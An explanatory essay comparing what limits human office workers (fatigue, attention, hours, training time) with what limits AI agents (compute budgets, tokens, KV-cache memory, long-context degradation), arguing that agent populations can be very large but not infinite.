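# What Limits Human Workers and AI Agents, and Why Agent Populations Can Be Very Large but Not Infinite

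## What it means for a worker to be limited

A worker's limits are the conditions that stop the worker from getting more done in a given time. Most of a person's limits come from having a body. People tire, sleep, attend to one thing at a time, and take decades to raise and train. AI agents are programs that carry out office work on a computer much as a person would. They have no body to rest or feed, but every step they take uses computing power that somebody has to supply and pay for. How much work agents could add to what people already do depends on which of these limits take effect first and how much they restrict output.

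Suppose a manager gives the same week of desk work to a person and an AI agent on Monday morning. The job is to read 200 customer complaints, sort them by cause, write a report on the most common causes, and get the finance department to approve the figures. The person reads until early evening, goes home, and comes back the next day. By Friday night, the person has worked about 40 of the week's 168 hours.

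The agent may get through all 200 complaints before lunch, and it could carry on through the night, but it has other limits. Its account may reach a spending cap on Tuesday, in which case it sits idle until the manager raises the cap. The complaints and its own notes may outgrow the amount of text the model can handle at once, so that it loses track of what it read early on. Even if neither happens, by Monday afternoon it has a draft and a question for the finance department, and it waits for the answer just as long as the person would.

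An *AI agent* is one running session of an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Two sessions of the same model count as two agents. The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word. If each complaint is 300 words long, the 200 complaints come to 60,000 words, or about 80,000 tokens. The *context window* is the largest amount of text a model can take into account at one time. *Compute* is computing power, which engineers count in operations or in chips of a standard kind. Developers use a great deal of it to train a model. *Inference* is running the trained model to get output. An agent does inference as it works, so each hour of its work uses compute. Agents' *resource budget* is the finite money, tokens, chips or energy available to run them in a given period.

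### Where the comparison comes from

The idea of a workforce made of software is older than today's agents. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) worked out what would follow if engineers could scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. He calls such a brain emulation an "em". An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Making another copy is profitable as long as an em earns more than its hardware costs to rent, so Hanson expects wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Copies would become cheap, but each would still cost money to run.

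Agents built on language models came before ems, though Hanson had expected AI other than ems to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. The economics of copying still applies, because it requires only that the worker be software.

The current catchphrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the definition behind the phrase: a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks through a keyboard and screen, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In the later essay, Amodei also asks the reader to picture the country as 50 million people.

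### What a worker without a body still needs

An agent has no body, so it has no metabolism, doesn't need sleep, doesn't age and doesn't have to be in any one place. Gizmodo quotes Hanson on the human limits: "We humans are made of meat", with brains that all run at one speed, take decades to build and have to be trained one by one. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2024) lists what agents have instead: continuous operation, perfect copying, instant creation and termination, and performance that does not decline with fatigue. Perfect copying is ordinary for software, but steady performance is a bigger claim, because an agent can lose track of a long task without being tired.

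An agent has no body, but it runs on particular chips in a particular building, and the chips need electricity, cooling and floor space. Hanson imagined em cities in which cooling pipes fill about half the volume, and in which ems using the most energy-saving hardware spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting the hardware.

Distance also remains a limit. Hanson estimates that ems running at a thousand times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay. A person takes roughly a tenth of a second to react, so an em at that speed takes roughly a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip between ems 15 kilometres apart.

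### The binding constraint

The *binding constraint* is the limit that holds down a worker's output at a given moment. Relaxing any other limit leaves output unchanged, so counting the limits on a person and on an agent is a poor guide to how much each can produce.

The standard illustration comes from farming. Liebig's law of the minimum, which the chemist Justus von Liebig popularised in the nineteenth century, holds that the scarcest nutrient, relative to what the plant needs, sets the plant's growth. A field short of phosphorus does not grow more barley when the farmer adds nitrogen. Once the farmer has supplied enough phosphorus, the next scarcest nutrient takes over as the limit. Textbooks draw this as a barrel with staves of unequal length, which holds water only up to the shortest stave. As a formula:

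output = the smallest of (what limit 1 allows, what limit 2 allows, what limit 3 allows, ...)

A worker's tightest limit determines how much the worker can produce, however many other limits there are. Suppose two workers check contracts. The first has a single limit, which allows four contracts a week. The second has ten limits, the tightest of which allows thirty, and so can check more than seven times as many. Removing the second worker's nine looser limits would not increase that number. Similarly, an agent that needs no sleep, food or holidays may still produce less than a person if its token budget runs out on Tuesday.

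Liebig's law is a simplification even for plants. *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum* (Tang and Riley, 2021) compared it with two other models on data from algae and plants that were short of two inputs at once, and found it the least accurate of the three. Newer models let several nutrients limit growth together, as *Two-way NxP fertilisation experiment on barley (Hordeum vulgare)* explains. Offices probably sometimes work the same way. A bigger token budget might let an agent check its own drafts, which would save time for an overworked human reviewer, so the budget and the reviewer's time would both be limiting output. The idea of one binding constraint fits best where one input cannot replace another.

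Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. Economists call such inputs *complements*, meaning that each loses value when the other is scarce. Amodei proposes asking what a task needs besides intelligence, and when that becomes the limit. The economist Tyler Cowen quotes the passage with approval in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), but he expects slower progress than Amodei does because he thinks human imperfections and existing laws and institutions are greater constraints than Amodei believes.

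### The argument in steps

The case for a very large but finite population of agents runs as follows.

1. A living body puts limits on a person's work that software does not share.
2. People can copy software, so one capable agent can become many.
3. Each copy uses scarce resources for as long as it runs.
4. At any given moment the supply of those resources is finite.
5. So the number of *concurrent agents*, meaning agents running at the same moment, can be very large but is finite.

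If the world can devote a finite amount R of some resource to agents, and each running agent uses at least r of it, then at most R/r agents can run at once. This limit is finite whenever r is greater than zero. Whether it is very large depends on how small r is compared with R, which is an empirical question about things like the number of available chips.

One objection is that r keeps shrinking. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, from May 2026, cites a Stanford finding that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. The same money now runs 280 times as many agents of that quality, but their number is still the budget divided by r, so it remains finite.

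*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economist Noah Smith (Noahpinion, 2024), argues against the worry that compute could become so cheap that nobody needs to ration it. Smith compares AI's dependence on compute to a skilled person's shortage of time. In his toy example, an AI could use a given amount of compute to handle a one-hour medical appointment, producing $1,000 of value where a human doctor would produce $200, or to do electrical engineering worth $2,000. Using the compute for the appointment would mean giving up the more valuable engineering work, so the human doctor takes the appointment, even though the AI is five times better at it.

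When a reader objected that compute would get exponentially cheaper, Smith answered that abundant AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more for AI to do. This answer depends on people always wanting more done than the available compute can do. This assumption about demand seems reasonable, but if it failed, some chips would stand idle and the price of an agent would drop towards its running cost, while the number of agents would still be finite.

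### Three meanings of "finite"

People who argue about whether AI labour is finite often mean different things by the word.

In the weakest sense, agents are limited if their number is finite at any given moment. Smith's statement that the world has a finite amount of compute at any point in time, and over any interval, is a claim of this kind, and so is the conclusion of the numbered argument.

A stronger meaning is *limited in its rate of growth*. The population cannot more than double within some shortest period, because factories take time to build. Smith's original post cited Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that turning energy into compute is hard. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, his critic suggests that a shortage of compute today is a reason to build more chip factories, and that failing to build them would be the worse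 mistake. Hanson estimates much faster growth for ems, with their economy doubling every few weeks. He bases this on how fast factories could duplicate their own mass and on the historical trend in growth rates. Doubling every three weeks means seventeen doublings in a year, or growth of more than 100,000-fold. This number is speculative because ems don't exist, but it shows that a limit on the growth rate may restrain a population very little.

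The strongest meaning is *limited for ever*, which means that the population never passes some fixed ceiling, however long it grows. A population that doubles every year has no such ceiling, even though it is always finite and its growth rate is limited. Showing that a ceiling exists requires a separate argument, usually from physics. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many short-run obstacles over the years, such as slow clinical trials, but he treats physical laws as absolute. Econlib gives one such physical limit, that a transistor gate can be no smaller than the width of a single carbon atom.

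The supply available at each moment matters most to a company planning next year's work, and a limit set by physics may be too remote to matter.

### The effective multiplier

A count of agents is not yet a measure of work. The *effective multiplier* is the useful output of a population of agents divided by the useful output of the human workforce they are up against. It is a product of five factors, each relative to the people:

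M = n × h × s × q × u

Here n is the number of concurrent agents per human worker, h is the hours each agent runs divided by the hours each person works, and s is the agent's speed relative to a person's. Quality, q, is the value of a finished piece of work relative to a person's version of it. Finally, u is the share of the agents' work that proves useful, relative to the same share for people. Duplicates, drafts that fail a check and unread reports don't count as useful.

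Suppose a firm of 100 people runs 200 agents around the clock, so n is 2 and h is 168/40, or 4.2. If the agents work five times as fast as people, multiplying n, h and speed gives 42. If the agents' work is worth 0.8 of a person's and only a quarter as much of it proves useful, the effective multiplier is 42 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 8.4. That is a fifth of 42, but still a great deal of extra work.

The factors affect one another. Number and speed draw on the same hardware, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains for ems. An em that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing hardware but about the same amount of memory. Where computing is the main cost, the same machines could run 1,000 workers at ten times human speed or 10,000 at human speed, and n × s is the same. The 1,000 faster workers would be better at *serial work*, in which each step has to wait for the one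 before. Where memory is the main cost, slowing a worker down reduces its output but saves little money.

Amodei's figures fit the same formula. If "millions" of copies means just one million, and each works at 10 to 100 times human speed, together they do the work of 10 to 100 million people working the same hours. Running all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 raises that to between 42 and 420 million. The image of 50 million people is near the bottom of that range. Amodei's definition requires work of higher quality than the best humans produce, but doesn't specify how much of the output the rest of the world could use.

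### Whether anyone claims infinite labour

Hanson, Amodei and Smith all describe a finite workforce. Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments take time, and remarks that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Most talk of infinite workforces comes from companies that sell agents. In a press release for Agentforce 2.0, Salesforce (2024) promised customers a "limitless workforce" and priced some of the agents' sales skills from $2 per conversation, or $2 million for a million conversations at that rate.

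In his December 2025 essay *Steam, Steel, and Infinite Minds*, Ivan Zhao describes companies running on "infinite minds that work while you sleep". Zhao heads the software company Notion, which he says had more than 700 agents alongside 1,000 employees. These are probably agents set up for particular jobs, each of which may run many sessions, so the count doesn't show how many were running at once. Zhao says agents are held back because the information they need is scattered across dozens of tools and people's heads, and because nobody has a good test of a strategy memo's quality.

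Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino come closest to a serious claim of unlimited supply in *Beyond the Sum*, where they write that creating and ending agents at will enables "perfect market elasticity". Supply is perfectly elastic when buyers can have any quantity at the going price. But their list of advantages also includes the freedom to move chips between agents, and a chip moved to a new agent no longer runs the old one.

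## What limits a person's work: energy, attention and hours

By six in the evening, an office worker who has been reading complaints since nine is slower and less willing to continue. Measurements of the brain's energy use don't support the idea that the worker's brain has run low on fuel.

### Energy and mental fatigue

The human brain runs on about 20 watts (Wang, 2026, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*), or about half a kilowatt-hour a day. It makes up 2% of body weight but accounts for 20% of the body's resting metabolism (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025, *The metabolic costs of cognition*). The brain uses only about 5% more energy during goal-directed thinking than at rest.

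Five per cent of 20 watts is 1 watt, so eight hours of hard thinking use about 29 extra kilojoules, or 7 food calories. A banana contains about 100. *The Central Governor Model of Exercise Regulation Teaches Us Precious Little* cites an estimate that a single effortful task adds at most 0.2 calories. A shortage in one part of the brain is still possible. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* cites animal experiments in which mental tasks lowered glucose in particular brain regions while blood glucose stayed level. But a tired office worker has not run out of energy overall, so mental fatigue must be something else.

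For years the best-known explanation was *ego depletion*, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource that exertion temporarily uses up. Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed it in 1998. Englert and Bertrams (2021) describe the usual experiment in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*. One group does a task that takes self-control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, while the other does an easy version. Both groups then do a second self-control task, and the first group should do worse if the idea is right.

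Many published experiments had that result. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a meta-analysis of 83 studies containing 198 tests. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* that their team found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations in this meta-analysis, which is substantial for psychology. But small studies tend to be published only when they find an effect, and when other researchers corrected the same data for this bias, the effect was close to zero.

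Hagger and Chatzisarantis then organised a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, and again the effect was too small to tell from zero. Dang (2016) objected in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* that the tiring task was too weak. In the original, participants got used to crossing out every letter *e* and then had to override the habit, whereas the replication only gave them complicated rules. The organisers say in *Developing an open science 'mindset'* that Baumeister's group had supported the protocol beforehand. Kathleen Vohs later led a test in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants and two procedures, which found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. Englert and Bertrams argue that this project doesn't settle the matter either. Still, after two failures on this scale, it is hard to believe that a few minutes of self-control use up much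 of any mental resource.

In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) kept 40 people at mental tasks for six and a quarter hours. A letter appeared on a screen every 1.6 seconds. In one task, participants judged either whether it was a vowel or whether it was a capital, depending on its colour. In the other, they said whether it matched an earlier letter. For 24 participants, the first task switched between the two judgements 12 times in every 24 letters, and in the second they compared each letter with the one three back. For the other 16, the first task switched only once, and in the second they compared each letter with the one just before it.

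Performance declined no faster on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. Both groups stayed above 80% correct and reported a similar rise in tiredness. The groups differed in the choices they made between blocks, when they could take a small reward that involved little waiting, effort or risk, or €50 that involved more. As the day went on, the hard group increasingly took the small reward when the €50 required waiting or effort, but not when it only carried a risk of winning nothing.

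Wiehler and colleagues also measured glutamate, the main chemical that brain cells use to excite one another, which can do harm if it builds up outside the cells. By the end of the day, the hard group had more of it than the easy group in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region that people use to override habits, but not in the visual cortex. The researchers propose that the brain keeps glutamate within bounds by making further effort less appealing. However, they had expected glutamate to rise in the hard group, and the gap opened because it fell in the easy group. A second measure, of how freely glutamate and a related chemical diffuse, rose in the hard group as predicted. This evidence is correlational and comes from 40 people, so the chemistry is much less certain than the change in choices. Soutschek and Tobler (2020), in *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and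 fatigue*, disrupted part of the region with brain stimulation and found that people tired less as their effort accumulated. This is closer to a causal test of the region's role, but it doesn't show that glutamate is responsible.

Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2013) argued that the feeling of effort is an estimate of what a person gives up by continuing a task, rather than a sign that some substance has run out or built up. *Feeling the force* gives their example of daydreaming, which is always available and immediately rewarding. A hard task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so it feels like more effort. If the reward for a task stays fixed as the hours pass, people should put less into it. The theory also explains why higher pay tends to improve performance even in exhausted people, which would be odd if they had lost the capacity to do the work.

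*Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) describes a problem for Kurzban's theory. People find it more effortful to match a letter with the one three back than with the one two back, even though the daydream they are missing is worth the same in both cases. Kurzban could reply that the harder version leaves less attention for daydreaming, but Otto and colleagues think the theory then depends too much on how one defines the opportunity cost. Wiehler and colleagues add that people with burnout or depression are often too tired to enjoy the alternatives. Researchers still don't agree on an explanation, and for an employer the theories differ mainly in the remedy. If fatigue is the feeling of missing something better, a bonus can outweigh it, but if it comes from a by-product that the brain clears during sleep, the worker will need to rest however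 good the bonus is.

### Attention

Kurzban's theory assumes that attention is scarce. If people could think about many things at once, working on one task would not mean giving up another. The simplest evidence that they can't is a delay called the *psychological refractory period*. Suppose someone has to press one key on hearing a tone and another on seeing a light. If the light comes on a fraction of a second after the tone, the second key press comes late, often by a few tenths of a second, as if the person had to deal with the tone before the light. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, take this as a sign that the central part of human thinking is strictly serial. They point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, though a player who could consider them all at once would have a great advantage.

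Otto and colleagues say people can do two tasks together only after a huge amount of practice, and only when the tasks use mostly separate senses and responses. They suggest this limit is a tradeoff for learning quickly. If two tasks share the same representations in the brain, practicing one helps with the other, but the tasks interfere when done together.

Switching between tasks also slows people down. In laboratory experiments, people typically respond about a fifth of a second more slowly just after a switch, and some of the delay remains even when they know the switch is coming and have time to prepare. Otto and colleagues note that people avoid switching when they have the choice. In an office, remembering where they left off probably slows people down more than the switch itself.

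People can also keep only a few things in mind as they work. In 1956, George Miller estimated that working memory holds seven items, plus or minus two, as *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) recounts. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the estimate to about four when people can't rehearse or group the items. Grouping lets people hold much more. For example, the digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 take up four places as separate numbers but only one as the year the Second World War ended. Experts get around the limit partly by learning larger groups, and anyone can write things down.

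Attention also fades when little happens. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The explanations are similar to those for fatigue. According to *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement*, some researchers think the effort drains a mental resource, while others think monotony leads people to withdraw effort. Either way, an employer can avoid much of the loss by replacing the observer every half hour, if it has enough people to take turns.

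Zheng and Meister put a single number on human throughput. They count how much a person's choices settle per second, in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the rate is

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

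Only differences that affect the result count. Hitting a key harder doesn't change the text and so adds nothing, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. Zheng and Meister ran no new experiments but gathered measurements from studies and competitions going back most of a century, including these:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
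| Playing Tetris at a high rank | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

By comparison, the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

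People dispute the figure of 10 partly because the rates in the table differ by a factor of ten, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) instead uses the phrase "tens of bits per second". Some of the spread probably comes from the method, because estimates fall when researchers account for more of the predictability of language. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks, though, Sauerbrei finds the argument "pretty airtight". Desk work consists mostly of conscious tasks, so this objection matters less for it than for dancing or bricklaying.

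Even at 10 bits per second, a person could type 288,000 words, about three novels, in a 40-hour week. Nobody writes that much, so typing speed rarely limits office work. People spend most of their time finding out what to write, and they have to do that one thought at a time.

Better equipment does little to raise the rate at which a person can communicate thoughts. Elon Musk hopes that a brain implant will let people communicate faster than their fingers allow, but Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would still send about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if a person could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. Adding people helps because 1,000 employees of a firm can think in parallel, although they can share their thoughts only by talking and writing, at the same slow rates.

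### Hours

Some of the best evidence on long working weeks comes from British weapons factories in the First World War, where men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. A government committee sent investigators to find out whether such hours were worthwhile. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed their records, including 122 weekly observations, mostly from 1916, on four groups in one large factory: about 100 women shaping the bodies of fuses, 40 women cutting screw threads, 56 men on heavier work and 15 boys on light work. Average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week. Most of the workers earned piece rates, so the factories kept good counts of each worker's output.

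Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour one. For the same weekly hours, working on Sunday cut output by about 10%. Pencavel estimates that six eight-hour days with Sunday off produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days, so output per hour was about a third lower in the longer week. Pencavel's follow-up, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), examined whether a long week also leaves workers too little time to recover before the next one.

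Pencavel's sample is small, and these were manual workers in wartime, who may have hidden their fatigue out of patriotism. Workers who fell ill from long hours were missing from the records while they were away, so the damage may have been greater than the results show. Office work may follow a different curve. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* compares Pencavel's results with a study by Collewet and Sauermann of Dutch call-centre agents, covering 8,641 agent-weeks. Those agents became slightly less productive as their hours rose, with no threshold. But none of them worked more than about 43 hours a week, so the study can't show what happens above 49 hours.

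Sleep sets a firmer limit. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Hans Van Dongen and colleagues studied 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. Some spent four, six or eight hours a night in bed for two weeks, and others went three nights without sleep. Those with six hours or less got steadily worse at tests of attention and memory, until they did as badly as people who had missed one or two whole nights. They were largely unaware of the decline, and their ratings of their own sleepiness rose much less than their errors did. Tired staff may therefore be wrong when they sincerely tell a manager they can carry on.

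Caffeine and prescription drugs such as modafinil can keep a tired person alert for some hours, but the person still has to sleep later. Shifts are a better way to keep a job running round the clock, though the employer has to pay several people. Between four and five people on 40-hour weeks can cover all 168 hours of the week, and with a good rota none of them is short of sleep. The committee's investigators found that workers who alternated between weeks of days and weeks of nights produced about as much on either shift, whereas the few women permanently on nights produced much less than day workers.

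### Numbers

Hiring more people overcomes most of the limits on one person, and a single industry can do it quickly. When British men left for the army, women took over much of the work in weapons factories, and by the end of the war they made up 78% of employees in ammunition and explosives. The factories reduced the training needed by splitting skilled jobs into small operations that a novice could learn. In one such operation, investigators saw no appreciable difference in output between experienced and fairly new workers.

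A country can find more workers among people who are already adults by bringing in immigrants, raising the retirement age or making it easier for parents to work. After that, it has to wait for children to grow up. Nearly everyone who will turn 20 in 2046 has already been born. The world's population is growing by a little under 1% a year, and at 0.9% it would take 77 years to double. Some workers take much longer than 20 years to raise and train. A surgeon, for example, may be well over 30 before operating without supervision.

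Training takes so long partly because nobody can copy a skill from one head to another. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer in about five minutes. Reading is one of the faster ways to learn, but *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* estimates that even a person who finished two books a week from the age of 8 to 78 would read only 7,280. One lecturer can address 300 students and one textbook can reach millions, but each student still has to do the learning separately. When an experienced worker retires, the replacement has to learn the job from scratch.

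## What limits a single AI agent: tokens, memory and errors

A new copy of an AI model starts with everything the model learned in training, so it doesn't need the years of practice that a new employee does. But it has no information about a particular job until the chips running it have processed the job's text, and the chips have to keep that text available for as long as the agent works.

### Reading and writing

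Suppose the agent opens the complaints ten at a time, or about 4,000 tokens per batch. The model processes all the tokens in a batch in parallel, a stage called *prefill*. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a "key" and a "value" for every token, both of which are lists of numbers. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys to find which earlier tokens matter, then uses their values. This comparison is called attention. The chips store the keys and values in the *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them.

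The model then writes its answer one token at a time, in a stage called *decode*. This stage is serial because each token depends on the one before. For each new token, the chips must read the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and the agent's whole KV cache. Both are stored in *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives formulas for both stages and applies them to Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model. The number of operations is

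operations per token = 2 × active weights + 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. Each of these weights requires one multiplication and one addition, or about 64 billion operations per token regardless of context length. The rest of the formula gives the number of operations needed for attention. A head is one of several comparisons that each layer makes in parallel, and d_k and d_v are the lengths of the key and the value. The operations for attention grow in proportion to the context length, because each token is compared with every token before it.

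The size of the cache is

cache in bytes = numbers stored per token in each layer × layers × bytes per number × context length

Kimi K2.6 needs 280 megabytes to store the keys and values for 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token, which is thousands of times more than the text itself takes up. All 200 complaints would need 2.8 gigabytes, and a million tokens in a model of the same design would need 35 gigabytes. Kimi K2.6 already compresses its keys and values, which takes extra arithmetic, and a model of the same shape without compression would need far more memory.

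### Why each added page makes later steps dearer

The agent doesn't pass the complaints through the model just once. After every batch, the program that runs the agent sends the whole conversation so far back to the model, with the new batch at the end. Leaving out the agent's own notes, the input over 20 batches adds up to

4,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + ... + 20) = 840,000 tokens

for complaints that are only 80,000 tokens long. With 400 complaints in 40 batches, the total would be about 3.3 million, nearly four times as much for twice the work.

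Providers avoid most of the repeated arithmetic by keeping the KV cache between steps, so that only the new batch needs prefill. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a test of AI hardware on realistic coding sessions, reports that the chips can reuse more than 95% of the input this way. But the cache takes up memory, and the chips must read it again for every token the agent writes.

Epoch AI estimated how much text the world could get from Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, counting all those sold by the end of 2025, if they did nothing but run Kimi K2.6. Each request produces 1,000 tokens of output, and only the length of the input changes:

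| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips together |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

With 16 times as much input, the same chips produce a fortieth of the output. Output falls this steeply because each input token is compared with all earlier ones, so the attention work in prefill grows with the square of the input length. Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange that starts with an empty cache. Real agents reuse most of their cache, so 500 million is probably too low for a long agent session. Reuse doesn't remove the whole slowdown, because each new token still requires reading 16 times as much cache. The average coding agent's request is nearer the middle row, at around 25,000 tokens, but sessions of several hundred thousand are fairly common.

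### Speed against numbers

An agent could write faster if it shared its chips with fewer others. In Epoch AI's example, a rack of 72 GB200 chips takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read Kimi K2.6's weights from memory. Each reading serves every user whose text the rack is processing at that moment, a group called a *batch*. Each reading serves few users when the batch is small, but a large batch needs more arithmetic, which makes every user wait longer.

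If B users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, the time to serve all of them, in milliseconds, is

time = the larger of (869 + 0.5 × B) and (1.5 × B)

The left-hand expression is the time spent moving data and the right-hand one is the time spent on arithmetic. Only the larger counts, because the chips can do both at once, starting on one user's prefill while they wait for the data for another's decode. Working the formula through for a few batch sizes gives:

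| Users at once | Time to serve them all | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.3 seconds | 770 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3 seconds | 330 | 667,000 |
| 10,000 | 15 seconds | 67 | 667,000 |

Up to 869 users, adding users raises the provider's total output a lot and reduces speed modestly. Beyond that, total output stops growing, and each added user only reduces everyone's share. With 25,000 tokens of input, the turning point comes at 130 users. Memory also limits the number of agents. A rack has 13.4 terabytes, enough for the model's weights and fewer than 400 agents with a million tokens each.

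Real racks are slower than this. When Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 measured runs, its estimate for one rack fell from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The lower estimate already includes the gain from *speculative decoding*, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This roughly triples decode speed when memory is the bottleneck, but does not speed up prefill.

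In practice, providers run large batches. Epoch AI's spot checks in spring 2026 found leading models writing at 30 to 60 tokens per second. Even 35 tokens per second is 26 words per second, about 13 times as fast as a good typist. An agent also spends time running tools and writing reasoning that nobody will read, so it doesn't finish work 13 times as fast. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents work several times as fast as humans on the software tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write a program in one go.

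### Tokens per task

The most detailed measurements of what a whole task uses come from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which Stanford's Digital Economy Lab published in April. Eight models each made four attempts to repair each of 500 real faults in open-source software. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single coding puzzle. Nearly all of these tokens were input, as the calculation for the complaints would suggest. In a closer look at one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading the cache cost more than anything else in every phase of the work, even though providers charge very little for each cached token.

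Token use varied widely between problems, runs and models. The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. When the same model ran the same problem four times, the longest run typically used twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models ranked in roughly the same order even on the 230 problems that all of them solved, so the difference comes from the models themselves rather than from attempting harder problems.

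Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run of a problem to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The agents also used more tokens on the 100 problems that no model solved, by less than half a million for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that agents carry on because they cannot reliably tell when a task is hopeless.

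A manager can't easily predict how many tokens a task will use from how hard it looks. Agents used more tokens on 6.7% of the problems that human experts thought would take a developer under 15 minutes than on the average problem rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked the agents to estimate their own token use before starting, the best correlation with actual use was 0.39, and every model guessed too low. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that specifying the task carefully cuts token use substantially on some coding tasks.

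These models are about a year old, and newer ones may waste fewer tokens. A task's token use depends heavily on how the agent goes about it, so the same chips can support many more agents if they work efficiently.

### Whether agents lose focus

An agent can overlook some complaints even when all of them fit in its context window. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one fact in a long text and asked models a question that shared no key words with it. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the models would be asked which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length it could accept. At that length, most of the other models scored less than half of what they had on short texts.

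In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Yufeng Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happened only because the fact was hard to find. Even when models could repeat the relevant passage perfectly, they did worse at mathematics, coding and answering questions as the input got longer, with losses of between 14% and 85%. Performance dropped even when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, so length does some harm on its own.

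Newer models do much better. In February 2026, Anthropic reported results from a test of telling apart eight very similar items scattered through a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, against 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5, which was less than five months older. These tests require a model to find things in a long text, which is easier than using the whole text at once, as the agent must when it decides what the most common complaints have in common. The repeated file views that Bai and colleagues counted may have happened because agents lost track of what they had read, though some were probably sensible second looks.

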